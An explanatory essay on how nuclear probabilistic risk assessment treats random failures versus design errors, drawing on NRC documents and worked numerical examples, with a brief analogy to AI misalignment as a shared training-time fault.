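# How probabilistic risk assessment treats design errors, and what that implies for AI misalignment

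## How a probabilistic risk assessment gets its number, and which failures it counts

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex system will fail and how bad the results will be. Engineers list the ways the system can go wrong, assign a probability to each step and add up the result. The method is best known for its use in nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, uses it to judge proposed changes to plants and to decide where its inspectors should look first. The method originated in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which more than 50 government staff and contractors produced under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

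Probabilistic risk assessment suits parts that break. If pumps of one type have failed to start 100 times in 10,000 attempts, an analyst can use a failure rate of 1%. But a pipe designed too narrow is inadequate from the day it is installed, without anything breaking, and there may be no past failures to count. Engineers have argued for half a century about whether the calculated number should include such design errors.

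The argument now matters for artificial intelligence too, because many researchers worry about misalignment, in which an AI model has goals or dispositions its developers did not intend. If a model is misaligned, the fault probably entered during training, so it would be in every copy before anyone used the model. People who estimate AI risk by counting how often models misbehave in use may then face the same difficulty as reactor analysts do with the narrow pipe.

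### Event trees, fault trees and failure rates

An assessment starts from the outcome that engineers want to prevent. For a power reactor this is usually core damage, meaning damage to the nuclear fuel severe enough that the radioactive material it releases could harm the public if it escaped from the plant. Core damage is less severe than a meltdown. In the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the fuel was first damaged about 40 minutes before it began to melt, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), an NRC guide.

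Analysts then list the initiating events, which are disturbances that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, a fire, an earthquake or a loss of grid power. They assign each event a frequency, the average number of times it occurs per year. If the frequency for loss of grid power is 0.05 per year, the plant loses grid power once every twenty years on average, though the actual gaps vary.

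For each initiating event, the analysts draw an event tree. The tree forks at every safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. If the grid supply fails, for example, the tree forks on whether the emergency generators start and, if they do, on whether the cooling pumps run. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends in either safe recovery or core damage.

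The probability at each fork comes from a second diagram, the fault tree, which engineers borrowed from aerospace work such as the Minuteman missile program. A fault tree starts with the failure of a whole system and works down to the part failures that could cause it, with logic gates connecting the levels. Under an "and" gate, every listed failure must happen, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities if the failures are independent. Under an "or" gate, any one failure is enough, and adding the probabilities is approximately correct when they are small. For example, a system with two pumps and one shared valve fails if both pumps fail or if the valve sticks. The second pump provides redundancy, meaning that it can do the whole job if the first one fails.

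The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a 2016 background paper, lays out the remaining arithmetic. The frequency of a sequence is the frequency of its initiating event times the probabilities of the failures along the path. Adding the frequencies of all sequences that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency, the calculated number of such accidents per reactor-year. Further analysis can estimate how much radioactivity would escape and whom it would hurt. In the recent assessments of American boiling-water reactors that Siu and colleagues cite, core damage frequencies range from about 4 in a million to about 8 in 100,000 per year.

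The accuracy of those totals depends on the failure rates used to calculate them, and most of these rates come from operating records. Plants log how often a type of pump had to start and how often it failed to. Analysts take an industry-wide estimate and adjust it with the plant's own record using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new data. When the NRC compared failure rates from operating experience with the values used in earlier assessments, they generally agreed. The procedure relies on pumps being similar enough that one pump's record is evidence about another.

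Whole reactors are much less alike. Dividing the world's reactor accidents by its reactor-years gives a core damage frequency between 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 1,000 per year, well above the calculated figures. Siu and colleagues reject this method for regulatory decisions because it treats plants of different designs as interchangeable and ignores decades of improvements. That seems a fair criticism of any single estimate, but the crude count has the merit of including accidents from every cause, even those no analyst thought to put in a tree.

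### Random failures and design errors

A random failure happens by chance in use, at a rate that engineers can estimate from records. In hardware, the randomness usually comes from wear. IEC (1997), a draft of the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems (IEC 61508), explains that parts differ slightly when they leave the factory, so they wear out after different times, and equipment with many parts fails "at predictable rates but at unpredictable (ie random) times". Some definitions are broader, such as the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling-industry glossary entry that also includes the slips of tired or inattentive people.

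A design error is a fault built into a system before use, which stays there until someone finds and removes it. Standards call the resulting failures systematic, a class that also includes failures caused by bad manufacturing processes or badly written procedures. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines a *systematic failure* (2014) as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the process or the procedures can eliminate. "Deterministic" here means that the failure recurs whenever the triggering conditions do.

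| | Random failure | Design error |
|---|---|---|
| When the fault arises | During use | Before use |
| Do identical units share it? | No, each fails in its own time | Yes, every unit made to that design has it |
| Does redundancy help? | Yes, a spare covers for the failed unit | Hardly, if the spare is a copy or relies on the same faulty part |
| What removes it | Repair, or a new part of the same kind | Redesign; a new part of the same kind has the same fault |

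In practice, the boundary between design errors and other failures is less clear. J. R. Taylor, a researcher at the Danish nuclear establishment Risø, found this while sorting reactor incident reports. In *Design Errors in Nuclear Power Plant*, Taylor (1974) points out that if the goal is to avoid all failure at any cost, every failure is a design error, since a stronger part would always have lasted longer. Designers have to accept some rate of failure. Taylor therefore defined design errors by hindsight, saying that one has occurred if experience with the system makes some other design preferable. In practice, Taylor counted a failure as a design error if the plant changed the equipment afterward. Taylor knew that this test would miss cases, because plants often repaired or replaced a failed part without finding out why it had failed.

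One of the reports that Taylor reprints shows how a design error can pass for an ordinary breakdown. At an American boiling-water reactor in 1971, the system that injects cooling water at high pressure in an emergency shut itself off during a test, because a sensor had wrongly registered too much steam in its supply line. The staff flushed the sensing lines, which seemed to cure it, and began to test every week. On the first weekly test the system shut off again. Going back over the records, the staff found that every successful test had taken place with little steam flowing in the reactor's main steam line, and that the failures had come at about 90 percent of full flow. Steam in the main line was disturbing the sensor. Nothing had worn out, and no amount of flushing would have helped; the plant chose a different flow-measuring device. (Its operator maintained that in a real emergency the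 main steam flow would have stopped within seconds and the system would have worked.)

Redundancy is the usual defense against random failure, and Taylor thought it had worked so well in nuclear plants that random failure had become only one of several contributors to safety incidents. Redundancy does much less against design errors, yet the calculation mostly covers the failures that redundancy already handles. According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a page by the consultancy exida, the committees behind the functional safety standards decided to count random failures in the probability and leave out systematic ones, because they thought a change of design or procedure could fix those permanently. A second reason, given in the 1997 IEC draft, is that the events leading to systematic failures are hard to predict. Nuclear assessments make a partial exception for common-cause failure,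 in which one shared cause disables several redundant parts, while structural engineers leave gross human error out of the reliability index, their calculated safety margin.

### Two pumps and one pipe

For example, a cooling system might have two identical pumps, either of which can do the job alone. Each pump fails 1 in 100 times the plant calls on it. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or 1 in 10,000. This is the system's per-demand failure probability, the chance that it fails when the plant calls on it.

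Both pumps draw their water through the same pipe. Suppose an engineer who has studied the drawings has a credence of 1 in 1,000 that the pipe is too small, credence being a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Suppose also that a pipe that is too small would starve both pumps every time. The expected failure probability is then

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011,

or about 1.1 in 1,000. That is eleven times the first figure, though neither pump has changed. Ten elevenths of the total now comes from a fault that the engineer is 99.9 percent sure does not exist.

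A third pump would hardly help. If the pumps fail independently, adding it makes the probability that they all fail a hundred times smaller, at 1 in a million per demand. But once the pipe is included, the expected failure probability falls only from 1.1 in 1,000 to 1.0 in 1,000.

The effect is also large for the whole plant. Suppose the plant loses grid power 0.05 times a year, needs these pumps each time, and suffers core damage if they fail. If we count only pump failures, this sequence contributes 5 in a million per year to the core damage frequency. Including the doubt about the pipe raises that to 55 in a million, more than half the highest total among the boiling-water reactors that Siu and colleagues cite.

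Multiplying independent probabilities has produced implausibly small numbers before. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, hired a contractor to estimate the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident, and the contractor put it between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. The commission did not use the estimate to reassure anyone. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), its staff came to see that the error came largely from uncertainty about accidents in which several parts fail for the same reason.

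### Chance and lack of knowledge

The two probabilities in the pump example express different kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty is aleatory when it comes from chance variation in the process itself. Someone who knew a pump's failure rate exactly would still not know whether it would start next time. Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from the limits of what the assessor knows. Siu and colleagues also use a pump to explain the distinction. In their example, the number of failures in a run of trials is aleatory, while the underlying failure rate, which nobody knows precisely, is epistemic. They add that where to draw the line is partly a modeling choice. The pipe, though, is a clear case of epistemic uncertainty, because it either is or isn't wide enough, and the 1 in 1,000 describes what the engineer knows about it.

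Assessors deal with epistemic uncertainty by reporting a spread of possible core damage frequencies, often with the mean as the headline figure. In an illustration from Siu and colleagues, a plant's frequency lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per year with 90 percent probability. The median is 1 in 100,000, and the mean is 2.7 times higher because a few high possible frequencies raise it. The pumps are an extreme case. Their true failure probability per demand is either 1 in 10,000 or 1, so the mean of 1.1 in 1,000 is not a possible value. Siu and colleagues concede that a mean has no intuitive meaning, but they defend it as a guide to decisions, and NRC guidance compares mean values with its acceptance limits.

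A mean also doesn't show how failures cluster. Suppose 100 plants are built from the same drawings and each needs its pumps once. If the 1.1 in 1,000 came from independent failures at each plant, there would be about a 10 percent probability that at least one plant lost cooling, and if any did, probably only one would. With the suspect pipe, the probability of any loss is only about 1 percent, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 100 plants lose cooling together.

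Testing also separates the two. A single successful start at full flow would show that the pipe is wide enough, and the expected failure probability would drop back to 1 in 10,000. The same start would give almost no evidence about whether the pumps fail once in 100 tries or once in 200. These results depend on the test reproducing the conditions of a real demand. The injection system in Taylor's 1971 report had passed its tests as long as the staff ran them at low steam flow.

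## Whether a design error can have a probability

The pump example gave a suspect pipe a probability of 1 in 1,000 and used that number in the calculation. But on 11 January 1999 Ashok Thadani, the NRC's director of research, told the agency's commissioners that a design failure was "not the sort of thing you can deal with in a probabilistic manner". The whole dispute takes up about two pages of the transcript, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Risk-Informed Initiatives* (1999).

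### The exchange of January 1999

The commissioners were discussing how far to relax the rules for equipment that risk assessments rated as unimportant. The NRC had already done so at the Comanche Peak plant, where 516 of 634 valves were rated as having low safety significance and the operator could test those valves less often. Such a policy depends on the assessments identifying the equipment that matters. David Lochbaum, a nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told the commissioners that the assessments missed a whole class of faults. He named several that plants had recently reported. Haddam Neck's emergency cooling pipes were too narrow, and the ventilation for Davis-Besse's emergency generators was inadequate. At Big Rock Point, a pipe had come apart between the reactor and a tank of sodium pentaborate, a chemical that helps stop the chain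 reaction.

Lochbaum's main complaint was that risk assessments treat design errors and other failures inconsistently. When an operator makes a mistake or a valve sticks, the plant retrains the operator or repairs the valve, yet the next assessment still assumes that such failures will happen at the old rate. When someone finds a design error, the assessment includes no rate for such errors.

The NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, asked Thadani whether this was true. He said it was and called it a recognized weakness. When she asked what his staff did about it, he said that a design failure was like "a blunder" and not really random, because "At a plant there is or is not a design problem." Jackson answered that the staff could still evaluate how important a design error was. Thadani then described importance measures, in which analysts assume that a system is unavailable and see how much the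 calculated risk rises. *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum 2000) reprinted the exchange but ended it just before Jackson's answer, which makes Thadani's remark look like the agency's final position.

Thadani was answering on the spot and didn't lay out an argument in steps. If he had, it might have run like this:

1. The probabilities in a PRA describe events that can happen again and again, such as a pump's failure to start.
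2. A design error is a fixed fact about one plant, which either has it or doesn't.
3. Once someone finds a design error the plant corrects it, so the past rate of such errors doesn't carry forward.
4. Therefore a PRA cannot treat design errors probabilistically.

There is some truth in all three premises, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

### Probabilities for facts that don't repeat

Whether a PRA deals only with repeatable events depends on what its probabilities mean, and people who built the method had written about this long before 1999. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, distinguish two ideas that engineers often confuse. They call the result of repeated trials a frequency and use "probability" to mean a credence, like the engineer's 1 in 1,000 for the pipe.

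To put such beliefs on a common scale, Kaplan and Garrick imagine a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone about to draw one blindfolded has a certain confidence that its number will be 632 or less, and they define that state of confidence as a probability of 0.632. Anyone can use the same scale to state their confidence in the outcome of a horse race that will be run only once. On this view, probability is the tool for reasoning when data are short, so a shortage of data is no reason to avoid it.

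One of their examples is close to a design error. Some people in Los Angeles had put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. Before he found it, the man would have said that reaching into the mailbox carried no risk, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. The snake's presence was a fixed fact, not a random event, and the two assessments differed only because the people knew different things.

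Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, later separated three ways to express how likely something is. A frequency suits repeated events. A single probability suits a one-off, such as whether a mission to Mars will succeed. A probability distribution over possible frequencies suits cases where a frequency exists but is unknown. An ordinary PRA uses the third for pump failure rates. Whether one plant's cooling pipe is too narrow is a one-off question, like the Mars mission, so it calls for a single probability.

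The same view of probability appears in the National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997). (The council is an American scientific advisory body, separate from the regulator that shares its initials.) The report describes degrees of belief as the usual basis for analyzing rare events, and quotes the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis, who wrote in 1990 that "probability is a measure of belief". So Thadani's staff already worked with credences, and Thadani would have needed some further reason to refuse one for a pipe.

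Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) point out that probability as a long-run frequency is well suited to chance variation. A probability that represents lack of knowledge, however, has to be read as someone's degree of belief. The drawback is that another engineer with different drawings may reasonably have a different figure for the pipe.

### Fixed faults and chance demands

Some design errors don't need this reading of probability, because they cause failures only under conditions that occur by chance. The injection system in Taylor's 1971 report always had the same faulty arrangement, but it shut itself off only when the flow in the main steam line was high. If one emergency in five had come at high flow, the system would have failed in a fifth of emergencies.

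Software engineers had already had this argument. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall discussions thirty years earlier in which some experts insisted that software fails systematically, so talk of its reliability was meaningless. In the 1990s, the National Research Council's committee still encountered the view that a program either works or doesn't, so its reliability must be zero or one. Bishop and colleagues say engineers now widely take "systematic" to mean only that the same circumstances will cause the same failure. Nobody knows beforehand which circumstances those are or when they will arise, and a per-demand failure probability expresses that uncertainty.

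Every possible input to a program can be pictured as a point in a space. The program's faults occupy small regions of this space, which one researcher cited by the committee called "error crystals", and the program fails when its stream of inputs enters one. The program stays the same, but the path its inputs take through the space varies. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, applies this reasoning to any artifact of comparably complex design. He writes in *Logic and Epistemology* that there is "nothing probabilistic" about the bug, but that the circumstances that activate it arise by chance.

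This answers Thadani only for faults that some demands trigger and others don't. A pipe that is too narrow for any emergency will fail whichever emergency occurs. So the only uncertainty is whether the fault exists, and the only kind of probability that applies to that is a credence.

### Errors that someone has corrected

Thadani told Jackson that when a plant identifies a problem, it corrects it. This is true of pumps as well as pipes, yet assessments go on counting pump failures after the repair, which was part of Lochbaum's complaint. There is a good reason for the difference, though Thadani didn't give it. A repaired pump is still the same type of pump and will wear again, whereas a pipe replaced with a wider one will not become too narrow again, so the old error is almost no help in predicting that pipe's future.

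The record of past design errors is evidence about the errors that nobody has found. American plants reported 3,540 design errors between 1985 and 1994, according to an NRC count that Lochbaum cites. With about a hundred reactors running, that is three or four per reactor per year. Many of the faults found in the late 1990s had been there since the plants opened. If corrections had left few errors to find, the reports should have dwindled, but they kept coming throughout that decade. An analyst who gave the next plant a zero chance of a hidden design error would be ignoring good evidence.

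But one a day is the rate at which errors were discovered, and it would be a mistake to use it in a fault tree as a failure rate. An error that lay in a plant for twenty years before it was found in 1990 counts once, in 1990. The count also depends on how hard people look. Quarterly reports of design, construction and installation errors rose from 86 in late 1995 to 177 in early 1997, then fell to 38 by that summer. The plants can hardly have changed that fast. More likely, inspectors and operators had searched harder for a while, or the last reports had yet to come in.

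### Thin data and the choice of comparison

A better defense of leaving design errors out would be that nobody can estimate their probability reliably, rather than that they have none. There is fairly strong evidence that such estimates are unreliable.

Records of breakdowns are plentiful because pumps start thousands of times. Design errors that would disable a safety system are much rarer, and the count of 3,540 doesn't show how many were of that kind. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, find that the reliability of digital control systems is also still hard to quantify, because operating experience is limited and analysts classify failures inconsistently.

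The probability of a design error also depends on which cases the analyst counts. To estimate the chance that one plant's emergency pipe is too narrow, an analyst could look at all emergency pipes in American reactors, only those from the same design firm, or only those that passed the same kind of review. These groups, which statisticians call reference classes, may give quite different answers, and the facts about the pipe don't determine which group is right. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, face the same problem with software. They interpret the probability that a program is imperfect as the share of imperfect programs among all those that might have been developed for the same task by comparable engineering methods. This makes the probability meaningful, but programs that were never written can't be counted, so an assessor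 still has to judge how good those methods are.

Plants also differ, so the objection that Siu and colleagues made to the crude count of the world's accidents applies to a pooled rate of design errors. Kaplan and Garrick partly answer it for ordinary events such as turbine trips. Analysts first estimate how much the rate varies among plants they judge similar, then adjust for the particular plant's record. This works well when every plant has had some trips, but a plant has no record of a design error that nobody has found.

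Kaplan and Garrick's proposal for accidents that nobody has thought of has the same problem. They add a category called "other" to the list of scenarios and estimate its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet, since anything that had would be on the list. This evidence is real but weak. After 3,000 reactor-years without an accident from an unlisted cause, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year at 95 percent confidence, which is about twelve times the highest total among the boiling-water reactors that Siu and colleagues cite.

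Kaplan believed that Bayes' theorem could take personal opinion out of probability estimates, since two people with identical evidence would have to reach identical probabilities. In practice, estimates have differed widely even for ordinary failures. The Callaway plant in Missouri and the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas were built from the same blueprints and materials, but their owners' assessments differed tenfold on how likely a flood in room 3101 at each plant was to end in core damage, and twentyfold on a small pipe break. Lochbaum, who gives this example, blames different methods and assumptions. Judgments about design errors would probably vary even more, which is a problem for anyone who wants to include them in the total. But the example also weakens the case for excluding them on the ground that the other numbers are objective.

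I don't think poor data can justify leaving design errors out, because leaving them out in effect gives them a probability of zero. The National Research Council committee noted that analysts who were reluctant to give a program a failure probability often dropped it from the fault tree, which amounts to assuming that it never fails. The committee preferred a rough upper bound, drawn from testing and expert judgment, and concluded that assigning such probabilities was not very different from handling other rare events. One member, the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, did not agree with that conclusion.

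### Existence, trigger and harm

In the 1999 exchange, Thadani's "is or is not" concerned whether a fault exists, while Jackson's "importance" concerned how bad things would be if it did. Neither mentioned how often a demand would trigger the fault. A risk estimate requires all three: the credence that the fault exists, the chance that a demand triggers it if it does, and the harm that follows.

The probability that the next demand fails because of the fault is the credence times the trigger chance. Three quite different situations can then give the same figure of 1 in 1,000:

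| Credence that the fault exists | Chance that a demand triggers it | What it might be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | A pipe that is probably wide enough, but useless if it isn't |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | A suspected software bug that needs an unusual input |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | A known flaw that matters only in rare conditions |

An engineer worried about the pipe should measure it. Measuring would be pointless for the known flaw, where the choice is between redesign and keeping the plant out of the rare conditions. Analysts can also mistake evidence about one quantity for evidence about another. An advisory subcommittee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was skeptical of a plan to have experts convert fault density, the number of faults in a given amount of software, into failure rates. Fault density is evidence about whether a fault exists, but it doesn't show how often the plant's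 demands would trigger one.

Risk achievement worth, the importance measure Thadani described, is calculated by setting the probability that a system is unavailable to one and seeing how the total risk changes. It shows which design errors would be serious, but not how likely they are. A moment later, though, Thadani made the distinction he needed, between whether a fault is present and how likely it is to cause a failure. Jackson had asked about a break in fire protection piping that floods part of a plant. Thadani replied that such a failure would appear in the database, and that the difficulty was not knowing whether a specific plant had the condition; if it did, "the probability is pretty high". That probability is a trigger chance, conditional on the fault. Multiplying it by a credence that the fault is present gives the probability he had said could not exist.

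### One expected failure, three fleets

Multiplying the quantities gives the right probability for the next demand but doesn't show how failures cluster, as in the earlier example of 100 plants that shared a suspect pipe. In a second example, 100 plants each call on a safety system 10 times, for 1,000 demands in all, and nobody repairs anything in between.

Three fleets each have 100 plants, and each plant faces 10 demands. In the first fleet, each demand fails independently with probability 1 in 1,000, so the expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. In the second, each plant has its own design, with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that defeats all 10 of its demands, so the expected number is 100 × 0.001 × 10 = 1. In the third, all the plants share one design, with a single 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that defeats all 1,000 demands, so the expected number is 0.001 ×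 1,000 = 1.

| | At least one failure | Ten or more failures | All 1,000 demands fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random failures | 63% | about 1 in 9 million | effectively never |
| Separate designs | 9.5% | 9.5% | effectively never |
| One shared design | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The chance that at least one of 1,000 independent demands fails is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. The chance that at least one of 100 plants has the fault is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent.

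An average of one failure describes none of these fleets well. Kaplan and Garrick warn against reducing risk to an average because that equates a likely small loss with an unlikely large one. They prefer a curve that gives the chance of each level of damage or worse, and each row of the table is a rough version of that curve. A plant operator who can absorb one failure but not ten would much prefer the random fleet, while someone who wants the best chance of no failures would choose the shared design.

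Repair changes the comparison, which supports Thadani's point about correction. Suppose demands come one at a time and engineers fix a design fault everywhere after the first failure it causes. The expected number of failures drops from 1 to 0.1 with separate designs and to 0.001 with a shared design. For random failures it stays at 1, since a replacement part is no better than the old one. But the benefit of repair depends on surviving the first failure and having time to fix the fault before the next demand. If a regional blackout or heat wave makes all 100 plants call on the system in the same hour, the shared fault disables it at every plant before anyone can learn from the first failure.

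Real fleets fall somewhere between the last two rows. Callaway and Wolf Creek were the only plants completed from their standardized design, so an error in it would have reached two plants rather than a hundred. Copies of a single AI model would be much closer to the bottom row.

The random row can also describe failures caused by design errors, not only by wear. Suppose all 100 plants are known to contain the same flaw, and a rare condition that arises independently at each plant triggers it on 1 demand in 1,000. The fleet then behaves exactly as if its parts were breaking at random, although every failure comes from a design error. How failures cluster therefore depends on whether many demands share an uncertain fact or a triggering event, not on the origin of the fault.

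### What "not random" can mean

Thadani was right that a design error has no rate of its own within a plant, because a pipe that is too narrow is too narrow every day. A design error also breaks the assumption of independence behind most of the multiplication in a fault tree. Both are good reasons not to enter a design error in the tree as if it were a component failure like a worn valve.

Neither is a reason to give a design error no probability. Before anyone measures the pipe, an engineer can judge, with better or worse information, how likely it is to be too narrow, and has to decide whether it is worth measuring. The demands on the pipe can also vary, so a fixed fault may still have an ordinary failure rate in use. An analyst who leaves the pipe out because its width is not random gets the same total as one who is certain that it is wide enough, and Thadani's argument gives no grounds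 for that certainty.

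## What nuclear risk assessments do about design errors

Analysts leave most design errors out when they calculate the core damage frequency of American reactors, though common-cause failure is a partial exception. For the rest, the NRC relies on engineering rules and inspections.

### The plant as built and operated

Before drawing a fault tree, an analyst has to decide what counts as success for each system. If the plant's engineering calculations show that one of two pumps delivers enough cooling water, the analyst draws a tree in which the system fails only when both pumps fail. The tree can't be used to check those calculations, so if the pipe the pumps share is too narrow to carry enough water, the analyst will still count a running pump as a success.

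The NRC's regulatory guide *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities*, last revised in 2020, describes how the agency's staff decide whether an assessment is good enough to support a decision. A utility builds its PRA to an industry standard and has outside experts review it. The staff can then concentrate on the main assumptions and the reviewers' concerns, according to the NRC web page *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society publish the standard, most recently as ASME (2024). The NRC's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026) would give the staff new instructions for reviewing PRAs and other systematic risk evaluations.

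A PRA has to represent the plant "as-built, as-operated", a term that refers to how closely the model matches the plant's current design, procedures and performance records. Sandia National Laboratories lists this definition among those the NRC endorses. A reviewer can compare the model with the drawings and the installed equipment, but the comparison won't reveal an error that is in all three.

At the 1999 briefing Gary Holahan, a division director at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Jackson that the quality of a PRA depends on understanding the as-built plant, because a PRA is a logic model of how the systems interact. Thadani added that if the documents describe one thing and the plant contains another, the analysts are very unlikely to notice, although teams that walk through the plant beforehand sometimes do. According to the NRC's transcript, he said that in general "PRA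 would not identify things like design errors". The NRC's *Issues and Recommendations for Advancement of PRA Technology in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2003), which the risk consultant Karl Fleming wrote for the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety, lists models that match the plant poorly among the recurring problems in industry assessments.

PRAs expose some poor designs. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (1984), a draft status report, lists changes that plant owners had made or promised because of what an assessment showed. A fault tree can reveal that two pumps depend on one valve, because the drawings show the valve, but it can't reveal that the valve is the wrong size.

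### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Analysts routinely account for failures that defeat redundancy by splitting each part's failure probability into a share for failures that affect that part alone and a share for failures that disable all the redundant parts together. The beta factor (β), which Fleming introduced in the 1970s, is the fraction of the failure probability in the second share.

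If plants had recorded 100 pump failures, and ten of them came from five events that each stopped both pumps of a pair, β would be 0.1. With a failure probability of Q per pump, the probability that both fail is

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

The two pumps in the earlier example each fail 1 time in 100, so with β at 0.1 the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 1.1 in 1,000. Treating the pumps as independent gave 1 in 10,000. Shared causes account for over 90 percent of the new probability, and adding a third pump would lower it only to 1.0 in 1,000.

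These totals match the ones for the suspect pipe, when the engineer's credence that it was too narrow was 1 in 1,000, only because of the numbers chosen. The situations are different. The beta factor represents events that keep happening, at one plant this year and another the next. The pipe is either too narrow on every demand or on none, and it could be too narrow at every plant built from the same drawings.

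Some design errors enter through β. If one pump model has a bearing that seizes in hot weather, and both pumps at a plant stop on the same afternoon, that event goes into the data used to estimate β. It stays there after the manufacturer replaces the bearing, unless analysts judge that it could not happen at the plant they are assessing. This partly answers Lochbaum's complaint that past design errors never count toward future risk, because the old event is evidence that pumps may share some other weakness. But the data also include failures caused by maintenance mistakes and harsh conditions, so β doesn't show how much of the risk comes from design.

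The method misses errors that have never caused a recorded failure. A pipe that is too narrow only for full emergency flow will pass every routine test, so the database will show no failure. The method also covers only groups of similar parts, usually within one system. An analyst cannot use pump data to find a flaw in the pipe that feeds the pumps, or a wrong assumption in the plant's heat calculations that affects several systems at once.

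Zhang, Bao and colleagues note in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* that existing analyses of common-cause failure in digital control systems deal mainly with hardware, whereas a design flaw could make the software fail everywhere at once.

### Completeness uncertainty

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook on uncertainty in PRAs, NUREG-1855, divides epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether a pump fails once in 100 starts or once in 200 is parameter uncertainty. Disagreement among engineers about whether a pump would survive flooding is model uncertainty. Completeness uncertainty is uncertainty about the risk from causes the assessment leaves out.

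A utility may have a PRA that deliberately leaves out a known risk, such as earthquakes. It can then extend the model, calculate an upper limit for the missing risk, or show that the risk would not affect the decision. None of these methods works for causes that nobody has thought of. For those, the handbook's advice includes a program of monitoring, feedback and corrective action. Design errors fall between the two cases, because analysts know that plants have them but cannot list the ones still hidden. In practice, analysts treat them like unknown causes.

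Monitoring helps only if it can detect the problem. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that corrosion had eaten deep into the steel head of the reactor vessel. Engineers had already studied the cracking that let the corrosive water out. Fleming concluded that their evaluations, both probabilistic and traditional, gave too little attention to epistemic uncertainty. Better evaluations would have considered other ways the damage could develop and examined more closely whether visual inspections could catch it.

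Experts seem to find it easier to discuss what is in a model than what the model leaves out. The NRC's *Workshop on the Treatment of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Uncertainties* (2012), held with the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, produced 133 issues about fires, earthquakes, shutdown conditions and the course of severe accidents. Of the 78 that the report describes in detail, six are completeness issues, such as how to credit operators who restore a lost function. The workshop wasn't meant to cover design errors, so this is only weak evidence that they are neglected.

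The NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.174* (2018) governs how a utility may use a PRA to justify changing its plant's license. The change has to satisfy five principles, of which only one depends mainly on the calculated risk:

- It must meet current regulations, unless the utility is asking for an exemption.
- It must be consistent with defense in depth, meaning several layers of protection.
- It must keep sufficient safety margins.
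- Any increase in risk must be small.
- The utility must monitor the effects.

An increase in core damage frequency below 1 in a million per year counts as very small. An increase of up to 1 in 100,000 per year counts as small if the plant's total frequency is below 1 in 10,000 per year.

Leaving out design errors does less harm than it first appears, because the emphasis is on changes in risk. Suppose a utility wants to test the two pumps less often, and expects each pump's failure probability to rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50. Using the earlier figure of 0.05 grid losses a year, and ignoring common causes, the core damage frequency rises by 15 in a million per year. Leaving out the 1 in 1,000 doubt about the pipe makes the total frequency badly wrong, but it alters the increase by only a tenth of a percent, because the doubt is there both before and after the change in testing.

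This defense fails when the change could introduce a design error. If the utility replaces the pipe, most of the added risk may come from the chance that the new one is the wrong size, which the analyst has left out.

### What importance measures show

Risk achievement worth, the importance measure Thadani described, is the risk calculated as if a component had failed, divided by the ordinary calculated risk.

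Take a plant where an initiating event happens once in 100 years on average. A safety system should respond to it, fails 1 time in 10,000, and leaves the core damaged if it does fail. All other accident sequences add up to 9 in a million per year. The core damage frequency is then

0.01 × 0.0001 + 0.000009 = 0.00001 per year.

If the safety system has failed, it becomes

0.01 × 1 + 0.000009 = 0.010009 per year.

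Dividing the second figure by the first gives a risk achievement worth of about 1,000, so an undetected design error that disabled this system would be very serious.

If engineers' credence in such an error is 1 in 1,000, the error adds 10 in a million per year to the plant's risk, doubling the total. If their credence is 1 in a million, it adds 1 in 100 million, which is negligible. The analyst reports the same risk achievement worth, 1,000, in both cases. This figure also depends little on the safety system's ordinary reliability. If the system failed only 1 time in a million, its risk achievement worth would rise slightly, to about 1,100.

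Omitting design errors can also distort the ranking of other equipment. Suppose the same plant has a backup that prevents core damage when the main safety system fails, and the backup fails 1 time in 100. Assuming the backup has failed raises the calculated core damage frequency from 9.01 to 10 in a million per year, a risk achievement worth of 1.1. The industry commonly treats a worth above 2 as a sign that a component matters, so the backup looks unimportant.

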